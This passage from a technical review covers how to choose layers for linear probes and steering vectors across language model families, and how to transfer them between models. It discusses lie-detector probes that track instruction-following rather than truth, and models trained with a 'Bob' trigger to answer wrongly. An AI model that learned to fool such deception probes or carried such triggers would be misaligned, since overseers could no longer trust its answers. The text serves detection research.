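Some datasets hide the effect of depth because their labels are so easy to read. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect which demographic group a sentence mentions. The sentences came in pairs that differed only in the word for the group, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". At the middle layer, AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of six models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). In GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, where they probed every layer, AUROC was close to 1 at every depth.

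They then built a more realistic dataset of 300 sentences, of which only 30% mentioned a group. The rest were neutral and had random labels. AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, which is nearer to the maximum than it looks. In a random pair of sentences, one from each class, both name a group with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, exactly one does with probability 0.42, and neither does with probability 0.49. If the probe ranks the first two kinds of pair perfectly and guesses on the third, it scores

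$$0.09 + 0.42 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.49) = 0.755.$$

The choice of layer mattered on the mixed data, where the best layer always beat the last one, by 0.9 to 6.0 points. In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was 1 or 2. If all twelve layers were equally good, only about one of the eight would peak in those layers by chance. The exact position of any single peak is less certain, because an AUROC from 300 sentences has a sampling error of about 0.03. Hai and Li attribute the early peaks to the signal being in single words such as "she".

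A researcher who saw only the paired sentences could have justified choosing any layer as an anchor layer. On the mixed data, an early layer would have looked best, but only because a word detector works best there.

### The embedding baseline

A researcher can train the same probe on the embeddings, before any layer has run, to find out how much of the original score comes from the words alone, without context. Training the probe on activations from an untrained copy of the network shows how much comes from the architecture.

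The baseline must combine tokens the same way the probe does. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) probed Llama-3-8B for concepts such as ambition. At the embeddings, a probe on the final token scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, because one word carries little information about a whole text. A probe on the average of all the embeddings was 87% accurate for ambition. Comparing an averaged probe in a middle layer with the final-token baseline would therefore attribute to the network about 37 points of accuracy that the words alone provide.

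*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compared several baselines on one task, classifying written descriptions into ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Same probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Same probe on the embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier using weighted word counts, without a language model | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The shuffled labels show that the probe's accuracy isn't an artefact of the fitting procedure. But the embeddings already provide 44 of the 53 points, so layer 11 adds nine, which the comparison with shuffled labels alone would not reveal.

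Subtracting the baseline can also understate what a layer adds. Suppose the embeddings and a deep layer both give 80% accuracy but fail on different examples. The difference is zero, although the layer contains information that the embeddings lack. This can easily happen in deeper layers, where information from context has replaced some of the information about word identity. Hewitt et al. (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measure how much adding a layer improves the predictions of a probe that already has the embeddings. They found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought. The choice of baseline can thus change which layer appears best.

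Some probes clearly beat word-based baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher than a classifier based only on which words occur, across the paper's three ways of sorting requests. They also beat classifiers based on short word sequences and on sentence embeddings from a separate model.

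A probe that beats the embedding baseline is using more than the individual words. It may still be using a phrase, an instruction earlier in the prompt or the format of the answer. A few layers of attention can bring any of these to the token that the probe reads.

### Two lie detectors at layers 4 and 5

Ordinary validation would have picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues re-created. They tested both probes at these layers and at the later layers they finally used. The results show the effect of validating on data that share a shortcut with the training data.

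The test data were answers to factual questions, which the model gave either as a helpful assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the basic test, every true answer followed the assistant's system prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by telling the prompts apart. A stricter version put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt.

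In three further tests, the false answer had a property that usually goes with the true one. In the first, a scoring rule in the prompt rewarded false answers, so the model gave them a higher probability. In the second, a character privately believed the false answer (that 7 × 6 is 13, for example). In the third, the prompt required a format such as square brackets, and only the false answer used it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones. The honesty probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the yes/no probe was trained on "Yes" and "No" answers.

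| Test | Honesty probe, layer 4 | Honesty probe, layer 22 | Yes/no probe, layer 5 | Yes/no probe, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own prompt | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers after the character's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer more likely | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| False answer matches the character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
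| False answer follows the required format | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

Eight of the ten early-layer scores are between 0.40 and 0.56, close to chance, even though the probes had reached their best validation scores at these layers. Held-out examples generated the same way as the training examples contain the same shortcut, so a probe that relies on it scores equally well on both. More validation data of the same kind would only have confirmed the choice of layer.

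The later layers avoid this failure but introduce others. The honesty probe scored 0.170 on the format test, far below chance, so it mostly ranked the answer that followed the instruction above the correct one. Every other published probe except the yes/no probe also scored below 0.4. The yes/no probe's developers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their own tests, which may explain why its results are so often the opposite of the others'. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many of these probes track compliance with instructions, or how likely an answer is, rather than truth.

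Changing the training data helped much more than changing the layer. One published probe, trained on plain true and false statements and read at layer 20, scored 0.105 on the format test. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled both possible replies by whether they were correct. A probe trained on this mixture, also read at layer 20, scored 1.000 on the format test and 0.976 when both answers came after the character's prompt. They designed the mixture to break the link between truth and compliance, so the character result is more informative than the format result.

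These tests rule out only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on all three tests with a planted shortcut, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The probe must be relying on some other shortcut that nobody has identified yet.

### Control tasks

Building a new dataset for every suspected shortcut is laborious. A control task keeps the inputs and changes only the labels. The idea comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who were studying probes for parts of speech. Such a probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without any information about the word's role in the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe for measuring this in two steps:

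1. Assign a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary.
2. Relabel the whole dataset with these assignments, so that a word has the same random label wherever it occurs.

The only way to do well on the new labels is to learn an arbitrary list. The probe's selectivity is the gap between its two accuracies,

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

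Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech. In ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but much less selective, so the layer that looked better depended on the measure. Word identity is easiest to read from early layers, so memorising a list of words should be easiest there too.

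A probe's selectivity is how much more accurate it is on the real labels than on random ones. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether a probe has used spurious features. High selectivity doesn't rule them out either, so the survey goes too far in taking it as a sign that the activations encode the property. Nothing in the honesty probe's prompts would predict random labels, so at layer 4 it would probably have high selectivity whether it read honesty or a shortcut.

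A control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in real text "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had found the opposite. The control task assumes that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, but those labels are easier to learn from activations that clearly identify each word. A control score therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and a property of the layer, which complicates comparisons between layers.

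A control task is more useful when its labels are built around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from the model's written reasoning would enable it to answer correctly without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers used two controls:

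- They gave all activations at one position the same random label, so that only position could predict it.
- They shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate but removed any difference between activations there.

A control probe trained on the second set of labels can still use position, so its AUROC measures how much position alone explains. The real probes have a higher AUROC for all 50 combinations of model and task, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't be the whole explanation. The difference could still come from another property that varies among activations at the same position, such as the model's confidence.

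### Removing the model's confidence

Confidence is a likely shortcut for truth probes, because models usually give true answers a higher probability. In von Klinski and colleagues' data, the honest answer was more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal is left once confidence is removed. The probes predicted a model's loss at each token, a number that is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The procedure has four steps:

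1. For each token, record the loss, the highest probability the model gave to any next token, and the length of the activation vector at the probed layer.
2. On the training data, fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the other two numbers.
3. Label each token by whether its loss was higher or lower than predicted, and train a linear probe on these labels.
4. On held-out tokens, compute the partial correlation between the probe's output and the loss, holding the highest probability and the vector length fixed.

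Vector length is included because, like anisotropy, it can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to the concept. The partial correlation between $x$ and $y$ with one quantity $z$ held fixed is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If a probe's output correlates at 0.5 with the loss and 0.6 with confidence, and the loss correlates at 0.7 with confidence, the partial correlation between the output and the loss, holding confidence fixed, is only 0.14. Carmichael computed a partial correlation on ranks, holding two quantities fixed.

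Controlling for confidence lowered the correlation between probe and loss in GPT-2 from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the control removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%. This share varies enough between models that a ranking by raw probe scores could partly reflect how strongly each probe tracks confidence.

The control also shows whether a model's best layer carries a detectable signal. In the two larger Llama models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the controlled correlation peaked at layers 0 and 1, at only 0.091 and 0.093. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as undetectable, because random probes and probes with too little data score in that range. These two models therefore have almost no such signal at any layer, while Qwen 2.5 3B reached 0.263 at 69% of its depth. A list of best layers alone would wrongly suggest that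 the models all carry the signal and differ only in where it appears.

The remaining correlation may still depend partly on the model's output. When Carmichael also held fixed the entropy of GPT-2's predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, the correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211. For a stricter control, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations and held that prediction fixed too. The correlation at layer 8 of 12 was then 0.140, so the middle of GPT-2 contained some information that the small network could not recover from the last layer.

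The 60% figure applies only to probes for loss. Loss is computed from the model's output probabilities, so confidence was bound to explain much of it, and the share could be quite different for a truth or emotion probe. Controlling for confidence can also remove part of the signal that a truth probe should detect, if the model is less confident because it represents a statement as doubtful.

### Relations that come only from depth

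Many quantities rise with depth, so two of them can also correlate strongly across layers without any other connection. Billa faced this problem when testing whether the logit lens predicts where steering works. For each of the five prompt types, Billa chose one target answer, built a steering vector at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured how much it raised the target's probability. Logit-lens accuracy and steering effect correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 across layers for the individual prompt types, and at 0.777 over all 130 combinations of layer and prompt type.

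Billa then controlled for layer number by using it as $z$ in the same partial correlation, which gave 0.507. The earlier figures are rank correlations and this one is not, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the relation is due to depth. The relation remained significant in four of the five prompt types, all but geography (0.372, p = 0.067).

This rules out a steady rise with depth as the whole explanation, but not a sudden rise. Two unrelated quantities that are both 0 up to layer 17 and both 1 from layer 18 correlate perfectly. They still do after the linear effect of layer number is removed, because a straight line can't reproduce the jump. Billa's accuracy curves have roughly this shape. The p-value for 0.507, below $10^{-9}$, is also calculated as if the 130 combinations were independent, although neighbouring layers resemble one another.

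As a second check, Billa shuffled the steering effects among the layers within each prompt type. None of 10,000 shuffles reached the pooled correlation of 0.777. The shuffle preserves the differences between prompt types, so the correlation can't have arisen only because some types have both higher accuracy and stronger steering. Depth could still explain it, because shuffling destroys the order of the layers, and any two curves that both rise with depth would pass. Billa acknowledges that the shuffle ignores the similarity between neighbouring layers and relies on the partial correlation to deal with it, but removing a linear trend leaves much of that similarity in place.

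A better test would compare the accuracy curve for one prompt type with the steering curve for another. If arithmetic accuracy predicted steering on analogies as well as it predicted steering on arithmetic, the relation would come from a depth profile that both share. Another option is Wolfram and Schein's block scrambling, which keeps neighbouring layers together while breaking the larger pattern.

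Billa also tested the prediction by steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy. For four prompt types, this gave at least 99.7% of the largest effect at any layer. For geography it gave only 0.1%, because lens accuracy peaked at layer 25 and steering worked best at layer 22. But the best steering layers for all five types were between 22 and 24, so always steering near the end of the model might have worked almost as well. An ordinary trained probe would not have helped choose a layer, because it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including the early ones where steering had no effect.

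## Can a probe be carried to another model by mapping one activation space to the other?

Most of the studies described so far train a new probe on every model, which requires labelled examples for each one. Reusing a trained probe would save that work, but its weights must first be mapped to the new model's activation space, because models differ in width and coordinates.

The order of the coordinates in a model's residual stream is arbitrary. If they were shuffled, and all the weights that read or write them were reordered to match, the model would produce exactly the same text. But a probe trained before the shuffle would multiply its weights by the wrong activations. The same problem arises between two separately trained models, because their coordinates don't correspond.

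Sadeghi and Becker connected their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with affine maps. Such a map multiplies one model's activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, to predict the other model's activation on the same text:

$$h_B(x) \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A(x) + b_{A\to B}.$$

They fitted $M$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in $M$. The penalty limits overfitting, which is a risk because $M$ has millions of entries. The data were 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once cut in half at a word boundary. No sentence had a concept label, so a transferred direction can work only if the map happens to match the directions along which the two models encode the concept. They fitted the map from B back to A separately in the same way.

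### Why probes and steering vectors need different rules

Steering moves an activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. The map predicts an activation in B for each of these two points. Subtracting the first prediction from the second removes the constant and the term in $h_A$, which appear in both, and leaves only $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. A steering vector therefore goes forward through the matrix, without the constant. (The method in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which steers large models with vectors from small ones, keeps the constant. This adds the same fixed vector whatever the behaviour.)

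A probe is a recipe for turning an activation into a score. To use A's probe on B, one first translates B's activation into A's space with the reverse map and then applies the weights:

$$w_A \cdot (M_{B\to A}h_B + b_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The probe's weights in B are therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$, where $M_{B\to A}$ is the map from B to A. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

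The two rules can give very different weights. Suppose A has two coordinates and B is identical except that its first coordinate is ten times larger. A's probe adds the two coordinates, so its weights are (1, 1). To give the same scores in B, the weights must be (0.1, 1). The steering rule would instead make them (10, 1), because a push of (1, 1) in A corresponds to a push of (10, 1) in B. The second coordinate would then hardly affect the score. The two rules agree for a rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

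Both rules come from Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They paired models from the same family and trained the two maps together so that each nearly undoes the other. A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested swapping the two rules. Probes carried into Gemma by the probe rule kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, whereas the steering rule left between −10% and 17%. Steering vectors carried from Gemma to Llama and Qwen by the probe rule had between −13% and 7% of the effect of those models' own vectors.

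### How much survives the transfer

Sadeghi and Becker compared each transferred direction with the target model's own direction, for truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC, so if the target's own probe scores 0.96, the transferred probe scores between 0.87 and 0.92. Transferred steering vectors, which were differences of class means, had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair.

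Probes may survive better because they are less sensitive to errors in the map. Let $e$ be the error the reverse map makes in predicting $h_A$ for some text. The transferred probe's score, constant included, is then

$$w_A \cdot h_A - w_A \cdot e,$$

the score that the original probe gives the same text in A, minus the error along a single direction. The rest of the error has no effect. This helps to explain how the probes kept so much although the maps accounted for only 13% to 47% of the variance on the concept texts, compared with 48% to 70% on neutral text. A steering vector has no such protection, because the whole mapped vector goes into the model. Part of the loss in steering may therefore come from the maps and not from a difference between the models.

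The comparison also favors probes, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. If the distance between the two classes shrinks by a third, an AUROC of 0.97 drops only to about 0.90, which still counts as keeping 84% of the above-chance AUROC. Measured by that distance, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, and they beat steering in nine combinations instead of 11.

The result was clearer for a third concept, whether the model can answer a trivia question. Probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance AUROC, while steering vectors kept 30% to 79% of their effect on uncertain errors, and probes did better in all six pairs by either measure. The labels came from each model's own answers, and the sets of questions the models could answer overlapped only moderately. A transferred probe therefore has to detect something about the target model beyond the text.

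The formal verdicts are weaker. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a share of at least 80% would count as strong transfer and one below 50% as weak. Every probe passed 80%, so the verdicts depended on steering. Nine of the 12 steering shares were between 50% and 80%, which made those combinations inconclusive. Only the probe transferred strongly for truthfulness from Llama to Gemma. Both the probe and steering transferred strongly for sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The 12 combinations are also far from independent, since each model is in four of the six pairs.

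As a control, they fitted a rotation instead of the affine map. Probes transferred about as well with the rotation as with the affine map in ten combinations, and worse in the two sentiment transfers into Gemma. They did not use the rotation for steering, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used rotations to transfer steering vectors between models of different widths, fitting the rotations on one set of concepts and testing them on others.

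### Describing directions by 300 shared prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used no fitted map. They ran the same 300 prompts through every model, recorded the last token's activation at one layer, subtracted the average and scaled each result to length 1. They then described any direction in a model by its cosine similarity to each of the 300 resulting vectors. This description has 300 entries regardless of the model's width, and each entry refers to the same prompt in every model. Bakker and Louizos used a similar idea but pooled all layers.

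Kim and Han computed directions for ten behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, toxicity and mathematical reasoning, in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2. Each direction was the difference between the average activations on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. Among the first four families, descriptions of the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79.

To test detection, they trained classifiers on the descriptions of prompts from four models and applied them to the fifth. When the held-out model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the classifier picked the right one of ten behaviours with an average accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.10 for guessing. The average AUROC for separating positive from negative prompts was 0.95.

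Some of this success may come from recognising benchmarks. The positive prompts for most behaviours came from different datasets, such as GSM8K for mathematics and CivilComments for toxicity, and the 300 shared prompts include samples from both. The classifier often confused gender bias with race bias, the two behaviours whose prompts came from the same benchmark. In Mistral, it recognised 100% of the gender-bias prompts but only 1% of the race-bias ones. However, the positive and negative prompts for refusal came from a single dataset, and refusal still reached an AUROC of 0.95.

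Steering transferred less completely here too. Kim and Han averaged the other four models' descriptions and used the average to weight Mistral's activations on the 300 prompts, which gave a vector in Mistral's space. Going from the strongest steering against refusal to the strongest steering towards it with this vector raised the refusal rate from 64% to 86%. Mistral's own direction raised it from 58% to 89%, and a random one from 79% to 82%. For sentiment, the transferred direction had less than half the effect of Mistral's own.

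Gemma's directions differed from those of the other families, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.19. The similarity ranged from about 0.62 for mathematics to slightly below zero for factual knowledge and science. When Gemma was the held-out model, ten-way accuracy was 0.16 and average AUROC was 0.74.

This may reflect the kind of direction Kim and Han used, which was only the plain difference of class means, more than a different way of representing the behaviours. In a later Gemma model, Sadeghi and Becker found that this difference was a poor probe, with an AUROC of about 0.6, because most of its length lay along directions unrelated to the concept. For sentiment, directions carried into Gemma had a cosine similarity of up to 0.64 with Gemma's own when both were adjusted for the spread within each class, but the similarity was slightly negative with the plain difference.

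### Predicting a circuit from a smaller model

A circuit is the set of components that a model relies on for a task, and finding one in a large model takes a lot of compute. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) predict a large model's circuit from a smaller model of the same family. They score the importance of every attention head and feed-forward block in the small model, then multiply the scores by a learned matrix to get scores for the larger model's components. To train the matrix, they run the larger model on a corrupted prompt, restore each component's original activation in proportion to its predicted score, and adjust the matrix until the output matches the model's output on the original prompt.

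Shao and colleagues rate a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it restores, averaged over circuit sizes. An untrained matrix scores 0.25. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, predicted circuits averaged 0.44 on tasks the matrix was not trained on, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model. But on multiple-choice questions, the best circuit predicted from the 1B model for the larger Llama-3 8B scored 0.51, compared with 1.02 for direct search. From Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B, the scores were 0.30 and 1.07. The paper reports the last result as 28% recovery, but 0.30 is barely better than the untrained matrix's 0.25.

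### Every map needs a pairing of layers

An affine map connects one layer of one model to one layer of another, and the 300-prompt method needs one such pair. A method that covers whole networks must match their layers, which the studies do in different ways. *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models by editing written explanations of their activations, uses the target layer at the same relative depth as the source layer.

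| Study | What it transfers | How it pairs layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Probes and steering vectors | Preset depth of about 0.44 in every model |
| *VERS* | Steering vectors | Same relative depth, about 0.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders | Fixed layer in the smaller model, most correlated layer in the larger |
| Kim and Han | Probes and steering vectors | For each model, the depth at which its directions best match the other families' |
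| Shao and colleagues | Circuits | Learned with the matrix |

Matching layers by correlation can give a different result from matching them by relative depth, even within a model family. Chen and colleagues paired layer 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M with layer 4 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M, while matching by relative depth would have given layer 6.

Kim and Han chose the layers to maximise the agreement between families, so the 0.79 is probably somewhat too high. Measuring that agreement also requires labelled prompts in every model, including the one used as the unseen target.

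Mapping between poorly matched layers can look just like a failure of transfer. Suppose a probe in model A has an AUROC of 0.96, and the map's error along the probe's direction is normally distributed and unrelated to the label. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the probe's scores within each class, the transferred probe has an AUROC of about 0.78. At a better-matched layer of model B, where the error is half as large, the AUROC is 0.89. B's own probe might reach 0.96 at both layers, so checking that the concept is readable in each model wouldn't reveal the problem.

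Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, measured how layer matching affects the transfer of TriviaQA hallucination probes across 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They changed only how the layers were matched, keeping the kind of map and the training procedure the same. The table gives the AUROC.

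| Layer matching | Models of similar size | Larger model mapped to smaller | Smaller model mapped to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by CKA similarity | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| Counted back from the last layer | 0.647 | 0.634 | not applicable |
| Same relative depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Learned, using several layers at once | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

With the CKA weighting, the probes would appear to barely transfer between models of similar size. The learned matching roughly followed relative depth, but it used several neighbouring layers to predict each layer, and its predictions were worse when it was limited to one. Relative depth was the best simple rule overall, but Sudakov and colleagues found that it fell furthest behind the learned matching when the two models came from different families. Pairs that included Gemma aligned worst.

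The pairing also explains part of Gemma's poor result in the 300-prompt study. Kim and Han repeated their detection test with every model at five-eighths of its depth. Gemma's layer stayed at 26, while the other four models' layers changed. The average accuracy over the five held-out models rose from 0.70 to 0.744, with a standard deviation of 0.181. The lowest of five scores can't be more than two standard deviations below their mean, so Gemma's accuracy must have risen from 0.16 to at least 0.38. Most of the gap to the other families may still remain.

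Sadeghi and Becker did not repeat their transfers at other layers. Within each model, the steering effect varied much more with depth than AUROC did, so poorly matched layers could account for some of the loss in steering.

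## How should a study across several model families choose and report its layers?

When a probe or steering vector does worse in a new model, a badly matched layer is always a possible cause. Researchers can rule it out with planning, most of which has to happen before they see any test scores, because after that they can no longer choose a layer or a pass mark independently of the results.

### Decisions to make before the sweep

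A study should choose its layers according to the claim it is testing. To show that a concept is readable in every family, researchers need one good layer per model. To show that it is readable at the same depth, they need every model's depth profile. To show that a direction carries over, they need to pair layers between each two models and compare the transferred direction with the target model's own direction at the target layer. Without these distinctions, researchers could easily mistake strong probes at each model's best layer for evidence that one layer suits all the models.

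For the preset layer, the plan should give the formula for relative depth, since dividing by $L$ and by $L-1$ can give different layers, and a fallback in case the layer isn't available. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to steer at 60% of the depth, but the autoencoders for Gemma-2-27B covered only layers 10, 22 and 34. They tried layers 22 (48%) and 34 (74%) and kept 22 because resistance to steering, which they were studying, occurred more often there. The resistance rate they report for Gemma is therefore the higher of two. A fallback such as "the available layer nearest to 60%" would also have given layer 22, without anyone looking at the results.

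The plan also needs a definition of failure. Suppose the claim is that a preset layer loses at most 0.02 AUROC in each target model compared with that model's own layer. Both scores come from the same test examples, so their errors partly cancel. If each score has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is

$$0.02\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.009.$$

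The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is then about 0.015 above the measured loss, so the study can confirm the claim only if it measures a loss of 0.005 or less. Researchers who do this calculation early can still collect more test data or choose a wider tolerance.

A result is also inconclusive when the interval includes the tolerance. Eftekharizadeh (2026, *What Would Falsify It?*) goes further and treats a failed intervention as showing only that the effect is "not established" for that layer, strength and measurement. This is the right way to interpret a failure at a preset layer, and even a full sweep over layers and strengths tests only one kind of intervention.

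For steering, the definition of failure should include side effects. Raj counted a steering setting as successful only if it changed the behaviour in the intended direction on new data. The setting also could not lower accuracy on any of three general benchmarks by more than a fixed limit, allowing for sampling error. With a limit of one percentage point, 23 of 24 settings changed the behaviour on new data, but only nine also met the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests.

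### Splitting the data

Each example belongs in one of three splits. The training split is used to fit the probe's weights or the steering vector, the selection split to score the layers, and the test split once, to compute the final score. Without a separate selection split, the layer must be chosen either on the test split, which inflates its final score, or on the training split, where the probe is scored on the same examples it was fitted to.

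Every model should get the same examples in the same splits, so that a difference between families can't come from one family having easier test questions. Raj did this for all four models, with 900 training, 300 validation and 300 test examples for sycophancy and 204, 68 and 68 for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). Eftekharizadeh assigned examples to splits with a hash, a fixed calculation on each example's identity, so an example goes to the same split whenever anyone repeats the procedure.

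Related examples have to stay in the same split. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, tested whether a model's later operations draw on one shared internal state. They gave each opening text several continuations and kept them together. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) kept each speaker's recordings in a single fold, except when the task was to identify the speaker. It also used the same folds and the same random starting weights for the probes at all 49 positions in the network. Otherwise some of the variation between layers would come from reshuffling the data.

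A selection split drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcuts, and for this reason ordinary validation favoured layers 4 and 5 for two lie detectors. At least part of the selection split should come from another dataset. With several training datasets, researchers can leave one out at a time. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained truth probes on four datasets of 400 statements each and chose layers by their training scores. It then checked the choice by training on three datasets and testing on the fourth, and reported the mean and lowest scores. When data are too scarce for three splits, nested selection can replace them.

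### Sweeping every model and freezing the layer

Researchers should next sweep the layers of every model, including the one that supplied the anchor layer. Sweeping only the models where the anchor did badly would give those models a second chance that the others don't get. Each sweep should cover the same number of evenly spaced layers, as Acharya and colleagues did with 12, so that deeper models don't get more chances of a lucky score. It should also include the embeddings as a baseline and a second curve from shuffled labels. The audio study plotted the shuffled-label curve at every layer, which shows whether the probe fits noise more easily at some depths than at others.

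A steering sweep has to cover strengths as well as layers, but running it in two stages can reduce the number of settings. Raj's search tests two strengths at every layer, then eight strengths at the nine layers around the best one. In a 32-layer model, this takes at most 64 + 72 = 136 settings per behaviour, compared with 256 for testing all eight strengths at every layer. However, the first stage can miss a layer that responds only to stronger steering.

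Researchers should then record the layer, the token, the strength and any other setting, and change none of them after the first test score. In Raj's protocol, "failure never triggers reselection". Ma and colleagues also chose layers and thresholds on validation data and froze them before testing, but they ran their full analysis on only two models, one Qwen and one Llama.

Carmichael chose each model's layer by its average score over seven random seeds, then scored that layer on a separate test split. Across 12 models from several families, the test and validation scores differed by 4.3% on average and by 14.1% at most, and the test score was lower in nine. The ranking of the families did not change. The choice of layer hardly mattered in this study, because the three best layers in each tested model differed by less than 0.015.

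### Reporting the preset layer and the model's own layer

For each model, the main table should give the test scores at the preset layer and at the model's own frozen layer, each with a confidence interval. Sadeghi and Becker present their preset and best layers side by side. If the families rank in the same order at both layers, the ranking probably doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the layer. If the order changes, the researchers can't claim that one family represents the concept better without explaining why one choice of layer is fairer than the other.

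A study should report the highest test score at any layer only as part of the selection penalty, which Jeon and colleagues give in brackets after each result.

The full depth profile should accompany the table, because the chosen layer alone can mislead. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied how models apply conditional rules given in a prompt. It decided in advance to use the layer where copying activations from another prompt most often changed the model's answer. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of changed answers was at least 0.95 from layer 23 until close to the point where the answer forms, so single test items decided which layer scored highest. The chosen layer varied between 23 and 27 across six languages, although in all six the condition peaked at layer 23 and the answer began to form at layer 30. Someone who saw only the chosen layers could conclude that the model handles the rule at different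 depths in different languages.

### Which rule should choose the layer?

The simplest rule takes the layer with the highest score on the selection split:

$$\hat\ell = \arg\max_\ell V(\ell).$$

Picking the layer where the probe scores highest on validation data needs no extra settings and works well when one layer is clearly best, but when many neighboring layers score about the same, the choice among them is close to arbitrary.

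Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, proposed the earliest informative layer. They had trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and wanted probes that would still find the right answer. Probes from the middle layers kept working in Bob's prompts more reliably than probes from late layers, so they chose the earliest layer whose AUROC was close to the best. If $A(\ell)$ is the validation AUROC on data like the training data, a layer qualifies when

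$$A(\ell) - 0.5 \;\ge\; 0.95\,\big(\max_{j} A(j) - 0.5\big).$$

For a peak of 0.92, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.899. At the layers selected with this rule, the best probe recovered 75% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful answers, even though it was trained only on easy questions answered truthfully and tested on hard questions in Bob's prompts.

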